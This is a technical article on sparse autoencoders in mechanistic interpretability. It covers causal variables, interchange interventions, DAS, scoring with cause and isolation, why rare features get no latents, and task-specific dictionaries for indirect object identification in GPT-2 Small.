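# Training sparse dictionaries on task-specific and contrastive activation data

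## Sparse dictionaries, causal variables and how a match is scored

As a language model processes a text, it produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, want to know what these numbers encode. One tool they use is a sparse dictionary, which breaks an activation into a few components drawn from a large set. Researchers hope that each component represents one recognisable thing.

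A capable model completes "Paris is in the country of" with France and "Paris is in the continent of" with Europe, so at some layer the activation at the word Paris carries both facts. If one part of that activation carries only the country, replacing it with the same part of Tokyo's activation should change the answer to Japan when the prompt is about the country, but leave it as Europe when the prompt is about the continent. Most dictionaries are trained on activations from general web text, and they often fail to isolate such a part. The cause may be the text or the training method, and telling which requires knowing what a dictionary is and how researchers score it.

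### Directions, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Activations in Llama 2 7B, Meta's language model, have 4,096 numbers each, so each one is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A linear direction in that space is a vector of length one, and its dot product with an activation gives the activation's strength along that direction. Work on dictionaries rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) states a strong form of it, in which a large shared set of meaningful directions exists and every activation is close to a weighted sum of a few of them, with no negative weights.

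There may be many more directions than dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other, but only a little as long as few are in use at once. Researchers call this superposition. It would explain why a single neuron (one of the 4,096 numbers) responds to many unrelated concepts, and why researchers don't expect to find one neuron for the country Paris is in.

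The usual way to recover the directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train separately on a large store of the language model's activations. For an activation $a$ it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The first formula is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $f_j$ is the strength of one unit, called a latent, and column $j$ of $W_{dec}$ is that latent's direction $d_j$. The reconstruction $\hat a$ is therefore a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark built on facts about cities, people and other entities, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an autoencoder for Llama 2 7B with 16,384 latents, four for each dimension of the activation.

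The standard loss over $N$ activations is

$$\mathcal L = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f_i\rVert_1\Big).$$

The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. The second term adds up the strengths of all the latents, so it falls as latents switch off, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Training usually holds every direction at length one. Without that constraint, shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

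The sum of strengths is an L1 penalty, used as a proxy for the average number of latents active per activation (L0), which is what researchers care about. It also reduces the strengths of latents that should be on. The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses one encoder path to choose which latents are on and another to set their strengths, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. A top-k autoencoder needs no L1 penalty because it keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each activation and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that top-k autoencoders achieve a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error than standard ones.

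None of these losses includes a term for countries or for any task. As Makelov and colleagues point out, good reconstruction from few latents is a proxy for the real goal of finding meaningful directions, and there is no list of the true directions to check against. Apart from the language model, only the training distribution ties a dictionary to a subject. This distribution is the mix of texts that supplies the activations in the sum, and for general-purpose dictionaries it is an enormous collection such as the Pile.

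### Causal variables and counterfactual pairs

To test whether some latents represent the country, we first need to specify how the country affects the output. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), specifies this with a causal model, a small diagram of quantities and the rules that link them. Its causal model for city prompts contains the city's country, continent and language, along with a variable for which of the three the prompt is about, and outputs the matching value. Each quantity is a causal variable, meaning that changing it should change the output as the diagram predicts.

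In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so you carry a one and get 42. If the model has a "carry" variable, setting it to its value in 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 17 + 25 to 32. The answer might not change this way, because a causal model is a hypothesis about the network and can be wrong. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B and none in Gemma 2 2B, and they say these models may not contain one.

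The two inputs, here 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, form a counterfactual pair of a base input, which the model answers, and a source input, which supplies the new value. An interchange intervention runs the model on the base input but replaces part of its activation with the value that part takes on the source input. Researchers prefer this to adding noise or inventing a value because most invented values would never occur in the model on any text.

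The choice of pair determines which variables an exchange can test. Paris and Lyon cannot test a country variable, because the right answer stays France whatever is exchanged. Paris and Rome can show that the country moved, but not whether the continent moved with it, because both cities are in Europe. Paris and Tokyo differ in country and continent, so they can test both.

### Replacing the country of Paris

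Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the country of" and the source sentence is "Tokyo is a large city". The source need not mention Japan. The exchange with a dictionary works as follows.

1. Run the model on the source sentence and record the activation $a_s$ at the last token of "Tokyo", at some chosen layer.
2. Run it on the base prompt as far as the same layer and record the activation $a_b$ at the last token of "Paris".
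3. Pass both activations through the encoder, which gives the strengths $f_s$ and $f_b$.
4. Take the set $S$ of latents that someone has chosen to stand for the country. Overwrite their strengths in $f_b$ with their strengths in $f_s$, and leave every other latent alone.
5. Decode the edited strengths, add back the part of $a_b$ that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and put the result in the place of $a_b$.
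6. Let the model finish and read its next token, which should be Japan. Then repeat the exchange with "Paris is in the continent of", where the answer should still be Europe.

Because step 5 restores the reconstruction error, the whole procedure comes down to

$$a' = a_b + \sum_{j\in S}\,(f_{s,j}-f_{b,j})\,d_j .$$

The edit subtracts the country latents that were on for Paris and adds the ones that were on for Tokyo. Mueller and colleagues restore the reconstruction error in this way. Huang and colleagues decode without it, and warn that the larger the error, the less the result reflects the model under study. The effect can be severe even when no latents are edited. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) replaced the model's layer 1 activations with reconstructions. The model kept 95% of its knowledge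 of the cities with OpenAI's top-k autoencoder, but only about half with a standard one by Joseph Bloom.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, starts with a causal variable and learns where in the activation to find it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as learning a rotation or other invertible transformation that splits the activation into orthogonal subspaces, one for each causal variable and one for whatever has no effect on behaviour.

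For a single variable it is enough to learn $k$ perpendicular directions. If they are the rows of a matrix $W$, the exchange is

$$a' = a_b + W^{\top}W\,(a_s-a_b).$$

The product $W^{\top}W$ picks out the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Paris's part goes out, Tokyo's comes in, and the rest of the activation stays exactly as it was, so there is no reconstruction error to worry about. The directions start out random. For each pair, training performs the exchange, runs the model to the end and computes the loss

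$$\mathcal L_{cause} = \mathrm{CE}\big(M_{a_b\to a'}(x_b),\; y\big),$$

where $M_{a_b\to a'}(x_b)$ is the model's prediction on the base prompt after the exchange, $y$ is the expected answer (Japan), and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. The gradient of this loss adjusts $W$ and leaves the model's own weights fixed.

A subspace trained only on country prompts may also carry the continent, since the loss doesn't penalise that. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term, the same cross-entropy averaged over prompts about the other attributes, with the base city's values as the expected answers. For example, the continent should stay Europe when the country changes. They call this multi-task DAS. The subspace size $k$ still has to be chosen, and they tried values from 32 to 2,048 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Boundless DAS, a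 variant introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), learns the size too.

An autoencoder learns only from activations, while DAS learns from labelled pairs and the model's answers, and each DAS training step has to run through the language model. In the RAVEL experiments, the autoencoder took about 100 seconds for a pass over 100,000 examples, and DAS took about 50 seconds for 1,000 pairs.

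### The cause score, the isolation score and their average

Huang and colleagues score both kinds of exchange with the same two numbers. Write $A$ for the target attribute (country), $A_b$ and $A_s$ for its values in the base and source cities, and $M'(x^A)$ for the model's answer, after the exchange, to a base prompt about $A$. The cause score is the share of such prompts on which the answer changes to the source city's value:

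$$\mathrm{Cause}(A)=\mathbb E\big[\,M'(x^{A})=A_s\,\big].$$

The isolation score is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the answer stays put, averaged over those attributes. With $K$ attributes in all,

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\mathbb E\big[\,M'(x^{B})=B_b\,\big].$$

The overall score, which they call Disentangle, is the average $\tfrac12(\mathrm{Cause}+\mathrm{Iso})$. They test only on kinds of prompts that the model answers well without intervention, so a wrong answer after the exchange is mostly due to the exchange.

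Here is a small example with invented numbers. Ten pairs of cities differ in country, continent and latitude, and the target is the country.

| What gets exchanged (invented data) | Country changes | Continent stays | Latitude stays | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The whole activation | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
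| Twelve chosen latents | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A DAS subspace | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |

As the first two rows show, doing nothing and replacing everything both score 0.5, so a published average of 0.5 is no evidence of having found anything.

The floor can be even higher. Chaudhary and Geiger paired each of 40 cities with every city, giving 1,600 interventions for each variable, so many pairs must share a continent. On those pairs, the continent answer is right whether or not the intervention transferred the continent. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, exchanging 89% of the raw neurons to transfer the country gave an average score of 71%, and exchanging 12% to transfer the continent gave 72%. The first exchange replaces nearly all the neurons and the second replaces few, and both scores are probably little better than the floor for that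 set of pairs.

DAS averaged about 95% on the same test through the first seven layers, which means that GPT-2 small holds country and continent in separate linear subspaces. A dictionary whose directions spanned those subspaces could score as well, so one that scores lower has missed some of that structure.

Some variables may not be separable in the model. Huang and colleagues could not separate a city's country from its language with any of their supervised methods. DAS is also not a strict upper limit. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team added non-linear steps to DAS and raised its accuracy for the country variable in Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 70%, averaged over layers. They also caution that a method with enough freedom may learn to compute the variable itself, in which case a high score is weak evidence about the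 model.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark reports a single score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the language model and the causal model give the same answer after the same exchange. In its city task, half of the base prompts are about the target attribute and half are not, so the score combines cause and isolation.

### Choosing which latents stand for the variable

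A DAS subspace is tied to a variable from the start, but an autoencoder's latents are unlabeled, so someone must choose which ones belong in the set $S$ in step 4. In the RAVEL case, this means deciding which of 16,384 latents represent "country". A low score can therefore occur either because the dictionary has no good latents for the variable or because the selection missed them.

Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the country from the latents' activations, with an L1 penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, and keep the latents whose weights exceed a threshold. This method takes little compute and requires no interventions, but it can select latents that predict the country even though the model doesn't use them to answer.

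A learned mask selects latents by their effect. Chaudhary and Geiger give each latent a number between 0 and 1 that blends its strength on the base input with its strength on the source input. They train these numbers with the same cross-entropy loss as DAS, lowering a temperature during training until each number settles at 0 (keep the base strength) or 1 (exchange it for the source strength). A masked dictionary thus gets the same supervision as DAS, and the main difference is that it can't rotate its directions. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly clean test of the directions themselves. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, latents chosen by mask did no better than raw neurons chosen by mask.

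Both methods fix one set of latents for all prompts, which disadvantages a dictionary that spreads a variable over many latents, with different ones active for different cities. Makelov and colleagues instead choose latents separately for each prompt. They take a counterfactual prompt that differs only in the variable they want to edit, then search for latents to subtract from the original activation and latents to add to it, so that the result is as close as possible to the counterfactual activation. Their search is greedy, meaning that it picks the best single change at each step instead of trying every combination. They compare the model's behaviour after the edit with its behaviour when the counterfactual activation fully replaces the original. They also measure how many latents the edit used and how large it was, because an edit that discarded the whole activation would succeed trivially.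 The method suits tasks in which one variable can change while the others stay fixed. This is possible for names in a sentence, but not always for a city's country, because changing the country to Japan, for example, means the city can no longer be in Europe. Even where the method works, success shows that some small edit exists for each prompt, but doesn't show whether any fixed group of latents should be labelled "country".

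## What it means for a dictionary to miss a variable, and why rare ones are missed

Researchers who say that a dictionary has a latent for France may mean any of four things.

1. Direction: a latent's direction points almost the same way as the one along which the model holds "France". The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
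2. Preservation: the reconstruction still carries the country, so a model that runs on the reconstruction still answers France.
3. Detection: a latent fires when the text is about a place in France and stays off otherwise.
4. Control: changing the latent's strength changes the answer as the causal model predicts. The cause and isolation scores measure this.

A dictionary can recover a variable in any of the first three senses but not in the next, so a claim of recovery means little unless we know which sense the researchers tested.

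### A latent that points the right way and never fires

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested how well a matching direction indicates that a dictionary has learned a feature. The test used a toy model small enough that every true feature is known. The model compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 well and dropping the ten that matter least to its training loss. Bal trained top-k autoencoders with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest direction. A match counted as a recovery if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and checked whether the matched latent fired and how switching it off changed the output.

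The better autoencoder, which kept four latents per activation, recovered all 22 features. Two of the matched latents had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 but never fired when their feature was present, so switching them off changed nothing. In a deliberately poor autoencoder that kept 13 latents per activation, 18 features met the threshold for recovery, but three of their latents did not fire.

Bal's abstract gives a much larger figure, up to 77% of the features that pass the bar. That figure comes from an earlier run of the poor autoencoder, in which 17 of the 22 matched latents were silent. Only one of the 17 had a cosine above 0.90, so the other 16 did not count as recoveries.

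The near-perfect silent matches arise because the toy model can represent two features that rarely occur together as opposite directions along one axis. Features 1 and 8 are such a pair, and the autoencoder learned one latent for their axis, pointing toward feature 1. The encoder passes only positive strengths, so this latent fires on every sample of feature 1 and on none of feature 8. But it can still control feature 8. When Bal forced the latent to a negative strength, feature 8 rose in the output by about 310 times as much as the other features moved on average.

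Using the signed cosine would have rejected these matches. Bal also checked only the closest latent, so others may respond to feature 8. The audit shows that a high cosine is poor evidence of detection, but it doesn't show that the dictionary lost the feature. It also covers only one training run per autoencoder. On a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, seven of 83 hand-written concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matching latents was silent. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often this happens.

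An inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction. Unless other latents compensate, the reconstruction will lack the variable even though the dictionary has a direction along that variable's axis.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong latents

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four types of autoencoder with the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some directions occurred thousands of times more often than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, a plain top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%.

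*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also measures detection, using a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together or only when a more general one is present. The paper reports how much variance each autoencoder explains, how closely its learned directions match the true ones, and how well each latent detects its closest feature. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the activation from the first few latents alone, did best on directions and detection despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, improved reconstruction by fitting the interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

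### Latents that follow a variable without affecting the answer

Practitioners usually look for latents by running the model on many prompts and ranking latents by how closely their strengths follow some behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether such rankings predict what happens when someone changes the latent. Google's Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit changed the activation four times as much. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap between ranking and effect but does not measure it.

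In a simple example from the same paper, two numbers in an activation are always equal on natural prompts, and the model uses only the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the output. Observing more natural prompts doesn't help, because the two numbers never differ on them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations can't determine the effect of an edit that leaves the directions along which natural activations vary, unless something else restricts how the output can depend on the activation.

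Guo and colleagues also compared two ways to predict the effect of switching off a single latent, in four pairs of model and autoencoder. One was a linear probe that fits the output to the latent's strength across prompts, and the other was the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activation. When switching off the latent had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, where many of the selected latents never fire, so it predicts zero for them.

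Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split. They gave each latent an input score for how well it captures patterns in the input and an output score for whether it has an understandable effect on the output. Few latents scored high on both. Steering, which means changing a latent to push the output toward a concept, worked two to three times better once they removed latents with low output scores.

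Tests of control can also be too lenient. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which some parts had to stay at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.73 on an editing test based on RAVEL, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. A similar average score for another dictionary would therefore be weak evidence that its training had found the model's own features.

### Four ways to miss a variable

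When an exchange fails to turn France into Japan, there are several possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The dictionary may have no latent for the value, or only a coarser one, such as a latent for European cities, which changes the continent along with the country. In both cases, a finer dictionary or more examples might help.

The variable may also be split across several latents, such as separate ones for Paris, French food and French politics. A combination of general latents can also represent something specific. Anthropic's researchers point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. The dictionary would then still encode the information, but it would have no New York City latent to exchange.

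Finally, the variable may remain in the reconstruction error. The exchange in the previous section adds Paris's own error back, so if that error encodes the country, the activation still encodes France no matter which latents we replace. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, look for variables left in the error by fitting a linear map from the activation to the error. If the map predicts the error well, the dictionary has probably missed some linear features.

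### Why a rare feature doesn't earn a latent

The training loss is one reason a dictionary might have no latent for a variable. The calculation below is not from a published source, but it uses only the standard loss from the previous section.

Take a feature that occurs on a fraction $p$ of activations, always with size $m$. If no latent represents it, the squared error is $m^2$ each time it occurs. If a latent points exactly along it and fires with strength $f$, the loss is $(m-f)^2+\lambda f$. This is smallest at $f=m-\lambda/2$, as long as $m$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, and the loss there is $\lambda m-\lambda^2/4$. The latent therefore saves

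$$m^2-\Big(\lambda m-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}\Big)=\Big(m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2$$

each time the feature occurs, and $p\,(m-\lambda/2)^2$ on average over all activations.

With $m=2$ and $\lambda=1$, a latent for the feature lowers the loss by 2.25 each time the feature occurs. If the feature occurs on one web-text token in 100,000 ($p=0.00001$), the average reduction is 0.0000225 per token. The same latent could instead split a common feature into two finer versions. If that lowers the loss by only 0.01 on the 1% of tokens where the common feature occurs, the average reduction is 0.0001, more than four times as much. The rare feature therefore gets no latent, even though representing it would help far more on the tokens where it occurs. It would have to occur about once in 22,500 tokens for the two reductions to be equal.

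If the feature instead occurs on half the tokens in the training text, the average saving is 1.125, which is easily enough for the dictionary to include a latent for it.

The calculation assumes that features are at right angles, so the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per feature. It also assumes that the number of latents is fixed, that training uses them optimally, and that the decoder's constant offset plays no part. The last assumption matters when a feature is common. At $p=0.5$ the offset can reconstruct part of the feature without any latent, which lowers the saving to 0.25, still 2,500 times the value of the refinement.

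Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) make a similar argument in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that every feature has size 1 and that a latent reconstructs its feature exactly, so each latent lowers the expected loss by $p(1-\lambda)$. A dictionary with $N$ latents should therefore represent only the $N$ most frequent features. They also assume for convenience that features are at right angles to each other, which they say is not true in real models.

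The size of a feature matters as well as its frequency. With $\lambda=1$, representing a feature of size 4 reduces the loss by 12.25 per occurrence, more than five times the reduction for a feature of size 2. A feature smaller than $\lambda/2$ never gets a latent under this loss, however often it occurs.

### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence on frequency comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Many latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. In the largest dictionary, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million live latents.

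The paper's later edition, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), describes how the team checked whether a concept had its own latent. They gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each one, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. This tests detection and doesn't show whether Sonnet uses the latent.

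Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Meanwhile, larger dictionaries split common concepts into more latents. San Francisco had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This fits the calculation above, in which a new latent may reduce the loss more by refining a common concept than by representing a rare one.

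Templeton and colleagues then tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They estimated how often each name occurred in a stand-in for the dictionary's training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance.

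Rare boroughs may lack latents because they seldom appeared in the dictionary's training data, or because Sonnet itself learned a weaker or less distinct representation of them. The team trained the dictionaries on a mix very similar to Sonnet's own, so a word that is rare in one is rare in the other, and the data can't show which explanation is right. Training the dictionary on different data would help only in the first case.

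### The argument for narrow data

The case for training on narrow text rests on several premises, each of which can fail.

1. The model holds the variable as one or more directions that are off on most text. DAS found separate linear subspaces for country and continent in GPT-2 small, but a subspace need not consist of sparse directions that an autoencoder could learn one at a time.

2. A web-text dictionary misses the variable because it is rare in that dictionary's training text. The Sonnet results are consistent with this but don't isolate it. The natural test is to keep the language model fixed and change only the text on which the dictionary trains.

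3. It's impractical to make the dictionary wide enough. O'Neill and colleagues argue that broad text forces a fixed number of latents onto the most common patterns. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that dictionaries trained on one subject captured more of its rare concepts than general-purpose ones, without scaling to billions of latents.

4. Narrow text makes the variable more common relative to whatever else competes for latents. Harmful requests, for example, are rare in web text and more frequent in chat logs. But a set of prompts about cities also makes each city's spelling, language and continent more common. Anything identical in every prompt costs no latents, because the constant offset covers it, while everything that varies remains a competitor.

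5. The training method gives the variable a latent once it is common enough. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by making all 3,200 of their artificial features equally frequent, at one activation in 160. The plain top-k autoencoder then recovered 99.9% of them, compared with 43% when frequencies varied. The other three types recovered almost none, and one of them found just 3 of the 3,200. Uneven frequency explains most of what the top-k autoencoder missed, but the other three failed without it.

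6. The model uses the latents that training finds. Nothing in the loss ensures this on any text, so it takes an interchange intervention to find out.

### What more frequent examples can't fix

A variable may not be a sparse linear feature. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) warns that sparse features suit yes-or-no properties best and may struggle with a concept that a model arranges in, say, a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. If such a feature is common, adding a latent for another arc can reduce the loss more than adding one for a rare feature. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. If the circular variable were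 more frequent, dividing it further would reduce the loss by more.

It's uncertain how often this happens in practice. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding latents soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real language models.

Absorption is another failure that may not depend on rarity. A latent for words beginning with S can stay off on "snake" because a more specific snake latent already carries that information. *C²R* (2026), which studies a training penalty meant to reduce absorption, found a slightly positive correlation between how common a letter was and its absorption rate across the 26 letters of the alphabet. Rare letters such as Q and X had rates below 0.1. The result covers only 26 features in one Gemma 2 2B dictionary trained with that penalty, but it gives no reason to expect that more examples would fix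 absorption.

Larger features can also crowd out smaller ones on the same tokens, and repeating the tokens leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if a dictionary is trained only on sentences about Paris and Tokyo, learning France and Europe separately wouldn't improve its reconstruction, because every example has both or neither. More sentences about the same two cities wouldn't change that, but sentences about Rome would, because Rome is in Europe but not in France.

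## Dictionaries trained on a single task: indirect object identification

If a variable is missing from a dictionary because it is rare in the training text, the most direct remedy is to train only on the task. Makelov and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They trained one set of sparse autoencoders on prompts from a single task and another on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They compared both with a dictionary computed directly from labelled prompts.

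In the paper's May 2024 edition, neither kind of autoencoder could match the labelled dictionary at editing what the model represents about a prompt. In the final edition, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, some of the task dictionaries came close. The task and the model were the same in both editions. The improvement came from changes to the training procedure and to the rule that decides which latents are active, and from more careful selection of the dictionaries to test.

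### The task and its three attributes

Indirect object identification means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Three attributes describe each prompt:

- the indirect object, which is the name that appears once (Mary);
- the subject, which is the name that appears twice (John);
- the order, which is whether the indirect object comes first or second in the opening clause.

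Any one of these can change while the other two stay fixed. Swapping the names in the opening clause changes only the order, and putting Kate in Mary's place changes only the indirect object. Every edit therefore has an exact counterfactual prompt, and researchers can run the model on that prompt to see what a perfect edit would do.

Makelov and colleagues generated their prompts from three sentence templates, 216 names and lists of objects and places, and kept one template for testing. GPT-2 Small gave the right name on about 91% of the test prompts. To measure smaller effects, they used the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the indirect object minus that of the subject. It averages about 3.3, so it can shrink a good deal before the answer changes.

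They picked this task because Wang and colleagues had already identified, in 2022, the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that take part in it. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from John. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

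The circuit has 26 heads, and Makelov and colleagues studied up to four activations in each. The query and the key determine which token the head attends to, the value is what it can copy from there, and the output is what it passes on. Each activation has 64 numbers, and they trained a separate dictionary for each location.

### A dictionary made of averages

The labelled dictionary rests on the guess that an activation is a sum of three vectors, one for each attribute, on top of an overall average $\bar a$:

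$$a(p)\;\approx\;\bar a+u_{\mathrm{IO}(p)}+u_{\mathrm{S}(p)}+u_{\mathrm{Pos}(p)}.$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, IO stands for the indirect object, S for the subject and Pos for the order. If the guess is right, the vectors are easy to find. Take every prompt in which Mary is the indirect object and average the activations. The subject and the order vary freely across those prompts, so their contributions cancel out, leaving the overall average plus Mary's own vector. Subtracting the overall average gives

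$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}}=\mathbb E\big[a(p)\mid \mathrm{IO}(p)=\mathrm{Mary}\big]-\mathbb E\big[a(p)\big].$$

Makelov and colleagues computed these averages from 20,000 prompts and checked them on another 5,000. The cancellation depends on the attributes being independent. When they aren't, the team recommends fitting all the vectors together by least squares. They also prove that if an activation contains no linear information about an attribute, the vectors for that attribute shrink to zero as the dataset grows, so including such an attribute by mistake does little harm.

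Changing Mary to Kate then takes one subtraction and one addition:

$$a'=a-u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}}+u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Kate}}.$$

This edit has the same form as the exchange of country latents between Paris and Tokyo, but it removes only one vector and adds only one. The researchers test it by editing a whole group of heads with the same function, since changing a single head often has little effect. Edit accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the same next word as it does with the real counterfactual activations.

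In the May 2024 version, Makelov and colleagues report that edits with the averaged vectors agreed with the real counterfactual more than 80% of the time in every case except edits to the subject. High agreement on subject edits means little, because the unedited model often gave the same word as the counterfactual.

An autoencoder could in principle learn exactly this dictionary, using three active latents per activation, each with a fixed strength. The success of the averages therefore shows that sparse directions for this task exist, at least approximately. A subspace found by distributed alignment search would not show this. So if an autoencoder fails to find usable directions, the model's representation is not the reason.

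When the researchers described each prompt by its first, second and third name instead of the original three attributes, the resulting vectors approximated the activations poorly. Pairing each name with its position gave almost the same reconstructions as the original attributes.

### Reconstruction, control and interpretability

Makelov and colleagues run three tests on each dictionary. The reconstruction test has two parts. To measure sufficiency, they replace the activations in a group of heads with the dictionary's reconstructions and divide the new logit difference by the original difference of 3.3. A score of 1 means the reconstructions kept everything the task needs.

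For necessity, they do the opposite and remove the reconstruction, which leaves the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the error holds nothing useful, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone. The score is

$$1-\frac{\lvert D_{\text{average}}-D_{\text{removed}}\rvert}{\lvert D_{\text{average}}-D_{\text{original}}\rvert},$$

where each $D$ is a logit difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original is 3.3, that the average alone gives 0.3, and that the average plus the error gives 0.9. The score is $1-0.6/3.0=0.8$, and the missing fifth reflects task information that the dictionary left in the error.

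The control test is the one in which the verdict changed. Given a base activation $a_b$ and the counterfactual activation $a_s$, the greedy per-prompt search described earlier picks a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to add, with at most $k$ latents in all. It approximates the solution of

$$\min_{|R\cup A|\le k}\Big\lVert a_b-\sum_{i\in R}f_{b,i}\,d_i+\sum_{i\in A}f_{s,i}\,d_i-a_s\Big\rVert_2 .$$

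The latents in $R$ must be active on the base prompt, and those in $A$ must be active on the counterfactual prompt. The smallest useful budget is $k=2$, which removes one latent and adds another. An edit with the averaged vectors also uses a budget of two.

A small number of latents doesn't guarantee a small edit. Imagine a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of indirect object, subject and order, of which there are about 93,000. It would reconstruct each prompt from a single latent, and a swap of two would replace the entire activation, with nothing disentangled. To catch this, Makelov and colleagues give every active latent a weight,

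$$w_i=\frac{(f_i d_i)\cdot(\hat a-b_{dec})}{\lVert \hat a-b_{dec}\rVert_2^2},$$

which is its share of the reconstruction once the constant offset is gone. The weights add up to 1, and the magnitude of an edit is the total weight it removes. If the averaged vector for Mary accounts for half of the reconstruction, an edit that removes half is about right, while one that removes 0.95 has thrown out John and the order along with her.

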